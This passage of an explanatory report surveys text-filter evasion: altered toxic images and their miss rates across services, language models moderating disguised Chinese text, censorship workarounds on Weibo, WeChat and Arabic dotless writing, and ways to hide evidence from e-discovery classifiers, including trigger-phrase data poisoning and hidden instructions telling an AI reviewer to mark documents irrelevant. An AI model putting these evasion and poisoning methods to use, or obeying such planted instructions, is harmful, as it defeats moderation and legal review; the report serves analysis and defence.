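
### Text inside pictures

Another way to avoid a text filter is to post a picture of the text. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) extended their study to this method in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*. They collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram and the Chinese platforms Weibo and Tieba, and found 240 toxic ones deliberately altered to avoid moderation. They identified 21 kinds of alteration and tested them on five commercial services in March 2023.

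The services detected an average of 97.8% of 150 unaltered toxic images. The next table shows the share of altered abusive images that each service missed, for the six most common tricks.

| Alteration | Share of altered images | Google | Microsoft | Alibaba | Baidu | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribbles over the text | 46.3% | 6% | 18% | 34% | 34% | 12% |
| Text written from right to left | 14.9% | 8% | 4% | 48% | 22% | 26% |
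| Blurring | 14.6% | 90% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotated picture | 7.9% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 100% | 18% |
| Mirror image | 7.5% | 100% | 86% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless pictures around the text | 5.4% | 100% | 0% | 72% | 10% | 6% |

Scribbling on the image was the most popular trick but one of the least effective. Nearly half of the people who altered an image used it, yet every service caught about two-thirds or more of the scribbled images. Mirror images almost always worked, but the audience has to flip them back to read them. People may well choose a trick because it is easy to apply and to read, without knowing how well it works.

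The error rates are all even numbers, which suggests that the researchers tested about 50 images in each case, so the figures are less precise than they look. They still show that a service can have very specific gaps. Baidu's filter missed every rotated picture. Google's caught all of those but missed all the abusive text surrounded by harmless pictures, which Microsoft's filter always caught.

### What retraining achieved

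In both studies, Wang and colleagues tried to repair a classifier by retraining it on examples that had fooled it. They could not access the commercial services' models, so they used their own BERT classifier. For text, they added 300 altered messages, all labelled toxic, to the training data.

| Alteration | Missed before retraining | Missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike character | 71.3% | 0.0% |
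| Word from another language | 76.2% | 5.9% |
| Word that sounds the same | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| Swapped letters | 45.6% | 3.0% |
| Harmless text around the message | 12.0% | 0.0% |

The classifier's accuracy on ordinary messages fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%. For pictures, the team used 1,000 examples to retrain both the OCR program that extracts the text and the classifier that labels it. Before retraining, the system missed between 44% and 100% of the images, depending on the trick. Afterwards it missed between 4% and 36%, and mirror images were still the hardest to catch.

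This is a large improvement for a few hundred examples, but the test was lenient. Because every altered message in the new training data was toxic, the classifier may have learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of abuse. The test contained no harmless altered messages, so a classifier that flagged every message with unusual characters would have scored perfectly. Nor would the problem show up in the accuracy figure if ordinary messages seldom contain such characters. The classifier also trained on the same kinds of alteration used in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind.

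### Language models as moderators

Perspective is still in service as of October 2026, but Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, will close it after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not directly help customers move to another service. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, one participant suggests switching to general language models, and another agrees.

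A language model must be able to read a disguised message to moderate it properly. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested this ability on school mathematics problems. They inserted one, two or three invisible variation selectors after every character, far more than the limit of five in *Bad Characters*.

| Model | No hidden characters | One after each character | Three after each character |
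|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |

When three-quarters of the characters in the input were meaningless, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved most of the problems, while Qwen3-30B solved almost none. Llama models also did poorly. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family.

The researchers then split the clean problems into single characters without adding anything. This had little effect on the larger models. For example, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. Splitting text can badly disrupt an older classifier, but these models' earlier drop in accuracy came mostly from the meaningless characters between the fragments.

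Instructions helped to some extent. With its reasoning mode off and one hidden character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems. Telling it to remove the hidden characters raised this to 66.0%, and also showing it an example raised it to 78.8%. Adding a long, irrelevant introduction to each problem, also disguised, lowered accuracy without instructions to 5.2%.

Moderating disguised text may be easier than solving mathematics problems written in it, because a model can often recognise an insult from a few words but will get a problem wrong if it misreads one number. But people who write toxic messages will not include instructions for removing the disguise, so the site's owner has to anticipate the disguise.

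Look-alikes are a smaller obstacle for language models, though not a negligible one. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many look-alikes and interpret them as the ordinary characters, but miss some. For example, Gemini could not identify a character that people would easily read as a 7. The researchers found such characters by asking the models about them. A model that cannot identify a character in isolation may still read a whole word correctly, because the other letters provide context.

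The most direct evidence on moderation comes from tests in Chinese. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on classifying 980 messages as hostile, abusive, harmless or too unclear to judge. The researchers disguised characters by writing their parts separately, so that 加 ("add") became 力口, or by using similar shapes from another script, such as the Japanese カロ. Readers can see these changes but can usually undo them. Two annotators identified the original character 99% of the time, even without a sentence around it.

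Across 176,916 comparisons between original and disguised messages, the share of harmful messages that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless messages that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Only 75.7% of the models' correct verdicts on the original messages stayed correct after the messages were disguised, but overall accuracy fell by just 5.0 points because some wrong verdicts became right.

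The models kept 81.6% of their correct verdicts when the researchers disguised only the background of a message, 77.3% when they disguised only the words the verdict depended on, and 68.3% when they disguised both. Disguising both also raised the share of harmful messages the models missed by 12.5 percentage points.

These losses are much smaller than the 75% in the test of IBM's classifier. But Wang and colleagues did not search for the most damaging alteration of each message, and they did not test invisible characters or direction controls. Even before any disguise, the models agreed with the reference labels on only about 65% of a balanced subset of the messages. The people who checked the labels often disagreed with one another, so some of the changed verdicts probably concern messages that have no clear answer.

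Warning the models that the text might be disguised barely helped. With characters from other scripts, the share of correct verdicts they kept rose from 76.2% to 77.6%. Showing the models a picture of the message had mixed results. It seemed to help with characters from other scripts, where the models kept 80.7% of their correct verdicts. When the researchers split Chinese characters into parts, the models kept 78.1% with pictures, compared with 83.6% with text. The picture test covered ten of the twelve models, so the comparison is not exact.

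The models also had to write down what they saw and what they thought the sender meant, which let the researchers locate the first mistake. In 16.7% to 33.8% of cases, depending on how strictly the researchers compared the texts, a model misread the characters. In another 9.6% to 14.6%, it copied them correctly but did not work out the message. The most common first mistake, in 26.5% to 38.9% of cases, was giving the wrong verdict after recovering the message. Restoring the original characters more accurately would not correct those verdicts. Many of them probably had little to do with the disguise, because the models also had low accuracy on undisguised messages.

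Chatbot companies face a similar problem with the safety filters that screen requests to their models. Wang and colleagues advise against treating unusual characters as suspicious in either setting, even though this could reduce missed messages. Dialect spellings, mixed scripts and playful typography are not harmful in themselves, and the models in their study already flagged more harmless messages when the characters looked odd.

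## How people use altered text against censorship

Under censorship, someone who gets past a filter may be sharing information it was set up to block, such as a doctor's warning about an epidemic. In the experiments described so far, anyone who gets past a filter counts as an attacker. Like spammers, people under censorship alter words so that software no longer recognises them, but most of their alterations are easy to see.

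### How platforms block keywords

Chinese companies are liable for what their users post, but the regulations define forbidden speech only vaguely. In *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues examined four Chinese apps on which people broadcast karaoke and chat with their audiences. These apps checked messages on the user's own device, so the researchers could reverse-engineer the software and read its blocklists. By May 2015 they had collected 17,547 different keywords. The companies' lists had little in common, except that one company's list was almost a copy of an old list from its owners' former employer. This suggests that officials give general directions and each company decides what to block.

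The largest app, YY, replaced words on one list with asterisks and silently discarded outgoing messages that contained a word from another list. In both cases, it also sent a server a report containing the sender, the recipient, the keyword and the whole message. A writer who avoided the listed words therefore avoided the report too.

WeChat, China's most popular chat app, checks messages on its own servers, so outsiders have to work out its rules by experiment. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, sent news articles to a group chat between three of its own accounts, one registered to a Chinese phone number. If the Chinese account did not receive an article, the researchers cut the text to the minimum that still triggered the block. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020) reports that WeChat blocked 516 combinations of words about the coronavirus between 1 January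 and 15 February 2020.

One combination was "pneumonia", "Li Keqiang", "Wuhan", "premier" and "Beijing". The server blocked a message only if it contained all five terms, in any order. Such a rule can block ordinary news about the premier without blocking every mention of his name. A writer can evade it by altering any one of the terms, though the message may still match another rule. Lotus Ruan, a Citizen Lab researcher, explains in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Q&A* (2020) that the sender gets no notice of a block and has to ask the recipient whether the message arrived.

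The lists change with events. YY added 45 terms about the outbreak on 31 December 2019, about three weeks before the authorities told the public that the virus could pass between people. It dropped five of them in February, including "epidemic". The dropped terms averaged 4.3 characters and the remaining ones 5.9, so Citizen Lab suspects the short ones blocked too much harmless conversation. Ruan told the South China Morning Post that WeChat blocked some keywords for a few days and others for months (*How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China*).

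Platforms can also leave a post up but make it hard to find. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found over 60,000 rules that removed some or all search results on eight platforms available in China.

### The Weibo experiment

Mandarin has many characters for each sound, which makes puns easy. The best-known example is the river crab (*héxiè*), which sounds almost like the word for "harmonise" (*héxié*), slang for censorship. But a popular pun soon becomes easy to block. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) describes a program meant to avoid this on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, by choosing a different sound-alike each time.

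The program finds all the characters that share a sound with each character in a censored word, ignoring tone. It then scores each possible combination:

score = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here p is a character's frequency percentile among characters with the same sound. For example, two characters at the 80th and 60th percentiles give a score of 140. The program picks at random from the 20 highest-scoring combinations. Common characters are easier to read, and they also appear in many innocent posts, so a censor who blocks the combination will block some of those posts.

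The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had previously censored and posted each one twice from new accounts, once unchanged and once with sound-alikes. They checked every minute for 48 hours whether the posts were still visible.

| Outcome | Original wording | Sound-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to others | 552 | 576 |
| Removed while the account stayed active | 31 | 177 |
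| Disappeared with a blocked or frozen account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |
| Average life of posts removed from active accounts | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |

The paper's summary says that altered posts lasted three times as long as the originals, but this applies only to posts removed from active accounts. The average for the originals comes from just 31 posts and leaves out the 195 that disappeared with their accounts. After two days, almost the same share of original and altered posts were still visible (54% and 55%). The altered posts were slightly more likely to appear at all, and those that Weibo removed individually stayed up a few hours longer, which gave people more time to read and forward them.

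Weibo rejected only seven of the unchanged copies at the moment of posting, although it had censored all of these posts before. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that this was because their new accounts had no followers and so attracted little attention, and because many of the posts concerned old news. The results may therefore not apply to a popular account that discusses a current scandal.

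In a second experiment, 22 Chinese speakers read the altered posts, three to each post. The researchers had told them that some words had been replaced by sound-alikes. They reported difficulty in only 2.9% of the readings, but could guess all the original censored words in only 30%. Most readers probably followed the general meaning, but they could misunderstand a message that depends on an exact name.

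Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues also estimated how much work it would take Weibo to respond. On average, the substitutes for one censored word would match about 47,000 innocent posts a day. A human censor reading 50 posts a minute would need more than 15 hours to get through them. For all 422 censored words in the study, the total is nearly 20 million posts a day, about a fifth of Weibo's traffic at the time, though posts that match several words are counted more than once. The estimate assumes that people read the posts. A language model could now do much of the sorting, although sound-alikes remain difficult for such models. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of coded Chinese reviews, cites tests in which language models often relied on memorised patterns instead of working out the sound.

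### The Ai Fen interview

In March 2020 the Chinese magazine *Ren Wu* ("People") published an interview with Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital. She said that she had alerted colleagues to a new virus in December and that senior staff had reprimanded her for spreading rumours. Censors soon removed the article from the Chinese internet.

Readers disguised the article and reposted it in at least five languages and 22 formats, including backwards text, emoji, Braille, Morse code and the Elvish of *The Lord of the Rings*, according to the Taipei Times (2020). One user, going by Turtledove, rewrote it in the earliest forms of Chinese writing, known from oracle bones and ritual bronzes. Coda Story reported that this version got more than 40,000 views on WeChat in an hour before the platform took it down.

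Radio Free Asia reported that some other copies lasted only minutes while others were still up hours later, though the disguise made some versions hard to read. Nobody posted plain copies alongside them for comparison, so the reports can't be used to tell how much time each disguise gained. The 40,000 views show that a post can reach a large audience within an hour, but it is unclear how many of those viewers could read the ancient characters, since some may have come to admire the effort.

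### Arabic without dots

Several Arabic letters share a basic shape and differ only in their dots. Early Arabic writing had no dots, so readers relied on memory and context. Unicode includes dotless letters, so a writer can return to the old style by replacing the code points of dotted letters with those of dotless ones.

| Sound | Ordinary letter | Without dots |
|---|---|---|
| b | ب (U+0628) | ٮ (U+066E) |
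| t | ت (U+062A) | ٮ (U+066E) |
| th | ث (U+062B) | ٮ (U+066E) |

In May 2021, during the fighting in Gaza and protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah in East Jerusalem, many Arab users complained that Facebook and Twitter were removing their posts. Al-Monitor (2021) reported that some began to write Arabic without its dots, and that websites converted ordinary text for them. The Egyptian news site Mada Masr ran an article about the method in dotless script, according to Hyperallergic's *People Are Using an Ancient Method of Writing Arabic*. The National reported that others moved the dots or mixed in Latin letters.

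The method probably worked on some filters. *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) found that removing the dots badly reduced the performance of Arabic language models on several tasks because the models did not recognise the dotless letters, but it also suggests that most native speakers can still follow the text. According to internal Facebook documents described in Arab News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, dotless writing had got past the hate-speech filters on Instagram, which Facebook owns.

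Some users tested Facebook by posting a picture of the words "Death to Israel" in dotless Arabic. The post was still up when Middle East Eye published *Facebook users deploy old Arabic font to bypass algorithm, support Palestinians*. This is weak evidence that removing the dots defeated moderation, since Facebook might have missed words in a picture even with their dots. But it shows that a method people adopted to protect political speech could carry a call for violence equally well.

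Altered spelling did not protect every account. A Gaza journalist named Slaieh avoided the usual words for "martyr" and "prisoner" and put symbols or spaces between the letters of militant groups' names. Arab News reports that he still had to open a new account for the 17th time. He also posted photographs of wounded protesters, which altered spelling could not disguise.

### Why most disguises are visible

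*How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a study of Weibo users, lists 14 ways to avoid censorship. They include sound-alikes, initials, emoji, split characters, shuffled word order and rotated pictures of text, but no invisible characters. Respondents considered satire, initials and sound-alikes the most effective, but the study did not test the methods on Weibo.

People evading censorship tend to use puns and emoji rather than invisible characters, partly because anyone can type them on an ordinary keyboard. An invisible character usually requires a special tool or a copied sample. Visible substitutes also spread more easily, because people who see them can learn them and use them in replies. Someone replying to a word that contains a hidden character will probably type the plain word and trigger the filter.

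English-speaking users have developed a similar vocabulary, known as algospeak. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) gives examples such as "seggsy" for "sexy" and "leg booty" for "LGBT". Readers need shared context to understand these, so a writer who makes a word too obscure loses part of the audience. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between being understood and avoiding detection.

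Visibly altering text can also be a form of protest. King-wa Fu, who studies Chinese media at the University of Hong Kong, told Coda Story that the people who rewrote the Ai Fen interview wanted to show their anger at the censorship, even if they failed to get around it. Hidden characters would have left the article looking normal, so readers would not have seen the protest.

Invisible characters would be more useful than emoji or an ancient script when readers need the exact words, as with medical advice, and the filter searches for literal matches. Readers wouldn't have to decipher anything. But invisible characters would fail if the platform removed them before checking the text, and they wouldn't help against a human censor, who would see the banned word in full. A pun might get past the censor or leave the writer some room to deny the meaning.

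### How platforms and regulators respond

The simplest response for censors is to add the new spelling to the blocklist. In 2015 the lists that Knockel and colleagues extracted contained sound-alike versions of Xi Jinping's name, along with the nickname "Steamed Bun Xi". In 2020 WeChat blocked "virus of officialdom", a pun on the Chinese word for coronavirus.

Companies also employ people to check what the software misses. The owner of two of the video apps had 74 content monitors, and its software took screenshots of video chat rooms every one to three minutes. YY's penalties ranged from a seven-day freeze to a permanent ban. In the Weibo experiment, six of the twelve accounts were blocked or frozen, but they had posted both plain and altered texts, so it is unclear which kind was responsible.

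On 11 October 2024, China's internet regulator and its education ministry announced a campaign against irregular language online. The notice, translated in Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation*, targeted distortions of the sound, form or meaning of words, along with online jargon and "obscure expressions". The campaign focused on prominent places such as trending lists and home pages. Its stated aim was a healthier environment for children, according to Jiang's *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online* (2024), published by the state newspaper China Daily. The writers' organisation PEN International objected in *China* (2024) that the campaign would further restrict expression.

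Many Weibo users blamed the censors for the language the censors were now complaining about. "There are too many 'sensitive words,' so we use homophones instead," one wrote, in a translation by China Digital Times. Another suggested that platforms publish their lists of blocked words. By 14 October many of these comments had disappeared too.

Another campaign, against "pessimistic and negative sentiments", began in September 2025, according to Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025). The regulator's targets included parents' complaints about their children and mockery of bosses. Changing a few words is less useful when the regulator objects to the tone of the whole post.

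### Who gains over time

Writers can gain hours by altering text, but there is little evidence that they gain more. In the Weibo experiment, the altered posts were no more likely than the originals to remain visible once published. Most of the rewritten Ai Fen articles also disappeared, although people kept producing new ones.

A coded word stops working sooner when it becomes popular. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues cite earlier research in which coded names invented by people were more entertaining than those generated by a program, but easier for software to decode. Random substitutions avoid this problem, but they lack the shared joke that helps readers understand a coded word and pass it on.

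Censors cannot keep adding words to a blocklist indefinitely, because each common word on it interferes with innocent conversation. Masashi Crete-Nishihata of Citizen Lab told the student newspaper The Varsity (2016) that censors would never catch everything through keywords and that users would not always escape detection. His view still seems to fit the evidence, but it predates language models that can judge a whole message. The Chinese moderation tests described earlier suggest that these models lose some accuracy on disguised text but still catch much of it.

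A few hours may matter a great deal in an epidemic or a protest, when people need information at once, but they matter much less to someone who wants to leave a permanent public record.

### What altered spelling costs the writer

A reader who searches for the ordinary spelling may not find an altered post, so the disguise works best among people who already follow the writer. Altered text is also harder to translate automatically, and The National shows an example of encoded Arabic that Facebook mistranslated.

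Screen readers read the stored characters aloud, so a post that sighted readers find easy may be useless to blind readers. A Chinese sound-alike should still sound roughly right, but emoji, Morse code and letters from another script will often come out as descriptions or nonsense.

Unusual characters can also identify the writer. Modern Arabic hardly ever uses dotless letters such as U+066E, so a platform can search for them directly without understanding the message. The tag characters in the 2026 spam campaign were easy to find for the same reason. A person who wants to avoid attention may be safer using an ordinary word in an unexpected sense, since its code points are not unusual.

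### Who decides what counts as censorship

People also use these methods to disguise abuse and other harmful content. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), a study of disguised Chinese insults, includes a remark about gold whose "full price" is 40,000, which sounds like a wish for someone's whole family to die when read aloud. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) gives the example "th!nsp0", an altered spelling of "thinspo", a term for images that encourage extreme thinness. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found coded terms in at least 11% of 1,755 potentially harmful videos recommended to teenagers on two Chinese platforms.

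A single blocklist may serve both political censorship and fraud prevention. YY's main list was full of political terms, and about a third of all YY's keywords concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Yet most of the updates that Knockel and colleagues observed over three months in 2015 responded to online scams. A tool that got past this list would have worked equally well for people commemorating the massacre and for scammers.

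Outside China, people often argue about whether a platform has applied its own rules fairly. Facebook called some removals of posts about the raid on the al-Aqsa mosque in May 2021 "enforcement errors", according to Hyperallergic. Walid Magdy and others analysed 448 Arabic posts about that month's conflict that Facebook had deleted, and concluded that more than half should have stayed up. The University of Edinburgh's headline, *Walid Magdy finds that deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules*, overstates this result. The study looked only at deleted posts, so it did not measure how much rule-breaking material Facebook left up.

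A review by the consultancy BSR found that Facebook's parent company enforced its rules too strictly on Palestinian Arabic content and too loosely on Hebrew content, the Columbia Journalism Review reports. Human Rights Watch (2021) collected many complaints but could not determine whether each removal was unjustified, because it lacked the data and Facebook, citing privacy, declined to discuss specific cases. The dispute is therefore hard for outsiders to settle, and users who distrust the platform have reason to disguise even posts that its rules allow.

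Ruan accepts that some moderation may be reasonable during a health crisis, but asks who does it and by what standard. Those questions are a better way to judge a case than the spelling of the post. A platform that publishes its rules, tells people when it removes something and allows appeals gives them an alternative to evasion. WeChat blocked messages without telling the sender, so the sender had no decision to appeal.

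### Whether to publish the tools

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues hoped that designers and activists would turn their method into a tool, perhaps one that ran in a browser. The best argument for such a tool is that people under censorship often lack the skills to build one themselves. Spammers can already automate their alterations, as the 2026 email campaign did on a large scale, so withholding a tool would probably hurt them less than it would hurt censored users. Random substitutions would also protect those users from the rapid blocking of popular puns. The tool might help them share accurate information, since WeChat blocked even neutral references to health policies that the government had already announced.

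One reason to withhold such a program is that it would work for anyone. A harasser without technical skills could use it to find a new spelling for every insult, and censors could download it too. The Weibo program had only 8,400 substitutes for its 422 censored words, few enough for a platform to store easily. Blocking every post that contained one would remove too many innocent posts, but the platform could use the list to choose posts for closer inspection by a model or a person.

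The danger to users is more serious. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues used new accounts with anonymous email addresses and phone numbers because they feared that existing accounts could expose the people behind them. Someone who used the same tool on a personal account would not have that protection, and the tool might lead them to write more boldly. The developer could not warn that person when a platform added the tool's substitutions to its list.

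Publishing measurements is easier to defend than distributing a ready-made tool. The measurements let people judge whether a few extra hours are worth the risk to an account, and a spammer could learn most of what they show by sending his own messages.

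## Hiding documents from legal search and review

During the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A company must often search its own files for evidence against itself, so it may be glad if the search misses the most damaging email. A social network, by contrast, normally wants its filter to catch as much abuse as possible.

### How lawyers search

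The side that has the documents, called the producing party, collects emails, chats and files from the employees involved. A vendor converts them to plain text, using OCR for scans. The two sides often negotiate search terms, and software finds the documents that contain them. Because a large case can involve millions of documents, many lawyers also use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a trained classifier predicts which ones are relevant.

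*Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes how lawyers and vendors use a model to find relevant documents. Lawyers label a starting set of documents as relevant or not relevant, and the vendor trains the model on those labels. The model then scores every other document by how closely it resembles the relevant ones. The producing party chooses a cut-off score, for example 80%.

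Most systems train the program in repeated rounds. In simple active learning, the program selects more documents for the lawyers to label, often those with the least certain classifications. When it performs well enough, it classifies the rest by itself. In continuous active learning, the program gives the lawyers its highest-ranked documents in each round and learns from their corrections. The lawyers stop when they find few new relevant documents. They assume the remaining documents are irrelevant, and nobody reads most of them.

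Finally, the lawyers check the result on a random sample. They may draw part of the sample from the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed. The main measure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Parties commonly accept recall of 70% to 80%.

### Where altered text can enter

Altered or badly extracted text can affect almost every step, and different people control each one.

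| Step | What can go wrong | Who could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A sensitive word contains a hidden or look-alike character | An employee |
| Collection | Someone alters files or adds misleading copies | The party or an employee |
| Text extraction | OCR misreads a poor scan | The vendor, or whoever made the scan |
| Preparation for the model | The program discards rare words | The vendor |
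| Training | Misleading documents or labels teach the model the wrong pattern | The party or its lawyers |
| Validation | The sample contains none of the altered documents | Nobody, if the sample is random |

An employee who alters a document before any dispute has time and attracts little attention, but has to guess which words lawyers will search for. Once a lawsuit has begun, a party to it knows what the other side wants and may be able to test documents against the review model, but it also has legal duties that make tampering much riskier. A vendor may know little about the dispute but controls the software that prepares the text.

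Altering a document can be harder to notice than deleting it. Guha and colleagues point out that a company's lawyers could easily spot an employee's deleted emails. An altered email is still in the mailbox and looks complete to anyone who opens it.

### The missing JVT emails

Guha and colleagues base their examples on a patent case, *Qualcomm v. Broadcom*. Broadcom argued that Qualcomm had given up its patent rights by taking part in the Joint Video Team (JVT), an industry group. Qualcomm denied taking part. It emerged at trial that Qualcomm had failed to hand over 21 emails from the JVT mailing list to one of its employees, and new searches found thousands of other relevant documents. The court sanctioned Qualcomm's lawyers, though the sanctions were later reversed on other grounds. No one used TAR in the case, so Guha and colleagues ask how a dishonest company could have used it to hide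 the emails.

Someone with access to the trained model in a technology-assisted review (TAR) system could try changes such as misspellings until the model classified an email as irrelevant. Guha and colleagues give an example in which "Unsubscribe from the JVT mailing list" becomes "Unsubscribw from the JVT mailing list mailing list". They did not test this on a TAR system, and rely instead on studies in which typos and synonyms misled other language classifiers. An ordinary keyword search for "JVT" would still find the altered sentence.

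They did demonstrate an OCR failure. After they converted an email to a compressed JPEG, the OCR program skipped an entire line. When they also changed some pixels, the extracted text lost almost every mention of JVT. The same could happen by accident. Lawyers often redact a document by printing it, blacking out passages and scanning it again, and an outdated OCR program might then produce text such as "Vnsvbscribe from the IUT mailing list".

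The vocabulary limit requires no change to any document, so the documents contain no trace of it. Many text classifiers keep only the most frequent words, for example the top 20,000. If "JVT" is not among them, the model receives "Unsubscribe from the UNK mailing list", where UNK is the unknown token, and cannot distinguish the JVT list from any other list with a rare name. An engineer could choose the limit to hide the name, but limiting the vocabulary is also a normal way to simplify a model, so the other side would have trouble proving bad faith.

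Most of these examples don't involve Unicode tricks, but the vocabulary example applies almost directly. If someone writes "JVT" with a Cyrillic Т, a whole-word model won't recognize the word in that document, but other documents are unaffected. Unlike the typo, this change also hides the word from a literal keyword search.

OCR would normally read the Cyrillic Т as an ordinary T, so lawyers who printed and rescanned an altered email to redact it would probably repair the text by accident. But problems arise when software relies on stored text that differs from what the page shows, as in the Noroboto contract tests.

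Altering one word may not be enough to hide an email about video standards, because a classifier could still find it from the many other words it contains. The 21 emails also came from an outside mailing list, so an employee would have had to alter messages already in the mailbox. Other subscribers might still have had unaltered copies, and the sender's address might have contained "JVT" too. Hidden characters are better suited to a document with one author and few recipients, such as an internal memo.

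### Poisoned training data

An altered email that misleads a trained model is an adversarial example, and it affects only how the model classifies that email. Data poisoning happens earlier, when misleading documents enter the training data and the model learns a pattern from them that affects how it classifies many other documents. In one study that Guha and colleagues cite, researchers poisoned a model that classified text as positive or negative. The model gave the answer the researchers wanted whenever a text contained a chosen phrase, such as "Apple iPhone", and behaved normally otherwise.

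In the JVT example, an employee who expects a lawsuit could save thousands of email drafts that contain the words "JVT Mailing List" followed by irrelevant material. If lawyers correctly label a sample of these drafts as irrelevant, the model may learn to treat "JVT" as a sign of irrelevance and then miss the genuine emails, even though no one has altered them.

Automatic backups can innocently produce similar collections of drafts. In *Oracle v. Google*, Google accidentally handed over eight automatically saved drafts of an email it wanted to withhold as confidential legal work. Google's screening software missed the drafts because they lacked the usual signs of confidentiality. The case shows that saved drafts can enter a discovery search unnoticed, though it didn't involve poisoning.

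Removing duplicates reduces the risk, but Guha and colleagues warn that this may fail when each copy differs slightly. Hidden characters could make that problem worse, because a program that looks for exact matches would miss otherwise identical files if each had an invisible character in a different place.

Guha and colleagues also discuss models that work from a description of the relevant documents instead of labelled examples. In 2022 they knew of no commercial TAR software that used such a model. General language models can now work this way, which avoids the danger of poisoned labels but not of altered documents. A new risk is that a document could contain a hidden instruction telling the model to mark it irrelevant, like those some scientists hid in their papers for AI reviewers.

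### Why a sample can miss twenty documents

Suppose a TAR system finds 8,000 relevant documents and discards 500,000 others. The discarded documents include 2,000 relevant ones, so the system's recall is 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%. Somebody altered 20 of those 2,000 that the system would otherwise have found. Without the tampering, recall would have been 8,020 / 10,000 = 80.2%.

The lawyers now read a random sample of 2,400 discarded documents. Each altered document has a 1 − 2,400/500,000 = 0.9952 chance of being left out. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the 20 is therefore about

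1 − 0.9952²⁰ ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

Even a sample of several thousand documents would probably miss every altered one. In a lawsuit over the drug valsartan, the court let the requesting party examine 5,000 documents that the other side considered irrelevant. A sample of that size would raise the chance of finding at least one altered document in this example to 18%. For a 95% chance, the lawyers would have to read about 70,000 documents.

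The recall estimate would not reveal the tampering either, because a difference of 0.2 percentage points is much smaller than the sampling error. A sample of 2,400 would contain nine or ten missed relevant documents on average, but the number could easily be as low as 4 or as high as 16 by chance, which would put the estimated recall anywhere from 91% down to 71%.

Even a sample that included one of the 20 altered documents might not expose the alteration. A lawyer would see a normal page and mark it as relevant, and the document would count as one of the nine or ten misses that everybody expected. Someone would have to examine the stored characters to learn why the system missed it.

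Recall also counts every relevant document equally, even though a lawsuit may depend on a handful of them. In an example from Guha and colleagues, a system finds 700 of 800 relevant reports but only 50 of 200 relevant emails.

| Documents | Relevant | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 800 | 700 | 87.5% |
| Emails | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |

The overall figure is within the usual range, although the search missed three-quarters of the emails. In a similar dispute in the antitrust case *Epic v. Apple*, the plaintiffs argued that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatically generated email. If these emails counted toward recall, they said, Apple could report overall recall above 75% while finding only 57% of the other relevant documents.

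Guha and colleagues recommend reporting recall separately for each type or group of documents, though they accept that a small group may contain too few relevant documents for a reliable estimate. Separate reporting would expose the problem with the emails in their example. It would help much less with 20 altered documents, especially if those were spread across several groups.

A relevant document can also stay hidden for a long time even if no one has altered it. Guha and colleagues put two JVT-related documents among 1,329 irrelevant emails and used one of them to start a simple active learning program, which then selected one document per round to be labeled. The program confidently classified the other document, notes from a JVT meeting, as irrelevant until about the 400th round. Lawyers who stopped earlier would have missed it. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that this was one small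 test of a very simple model.

Random sampling is poorly suited to finding rare, deliberate tampering, but a computer can check all 500,000 discarded documents for invisible characters or words that mix alphabets. Lawyers can then read the suspicious ones. A company with Russian or Greek offices would get more false alarms, but the list should still be much shorter than 70,000 documents. The check has to use the original files, so the vendor should keep them alongside any cleaned copies.

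### Attacks on search engines

Tests of search engines provide direct evidence that altered characters can hide whole documents. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher and colleagues tested Google, Bing and Elasticsearch. Elasticsearch is open-source software that people can run on their own documents, so it is the closest of the three to a search system for a private legal archive.

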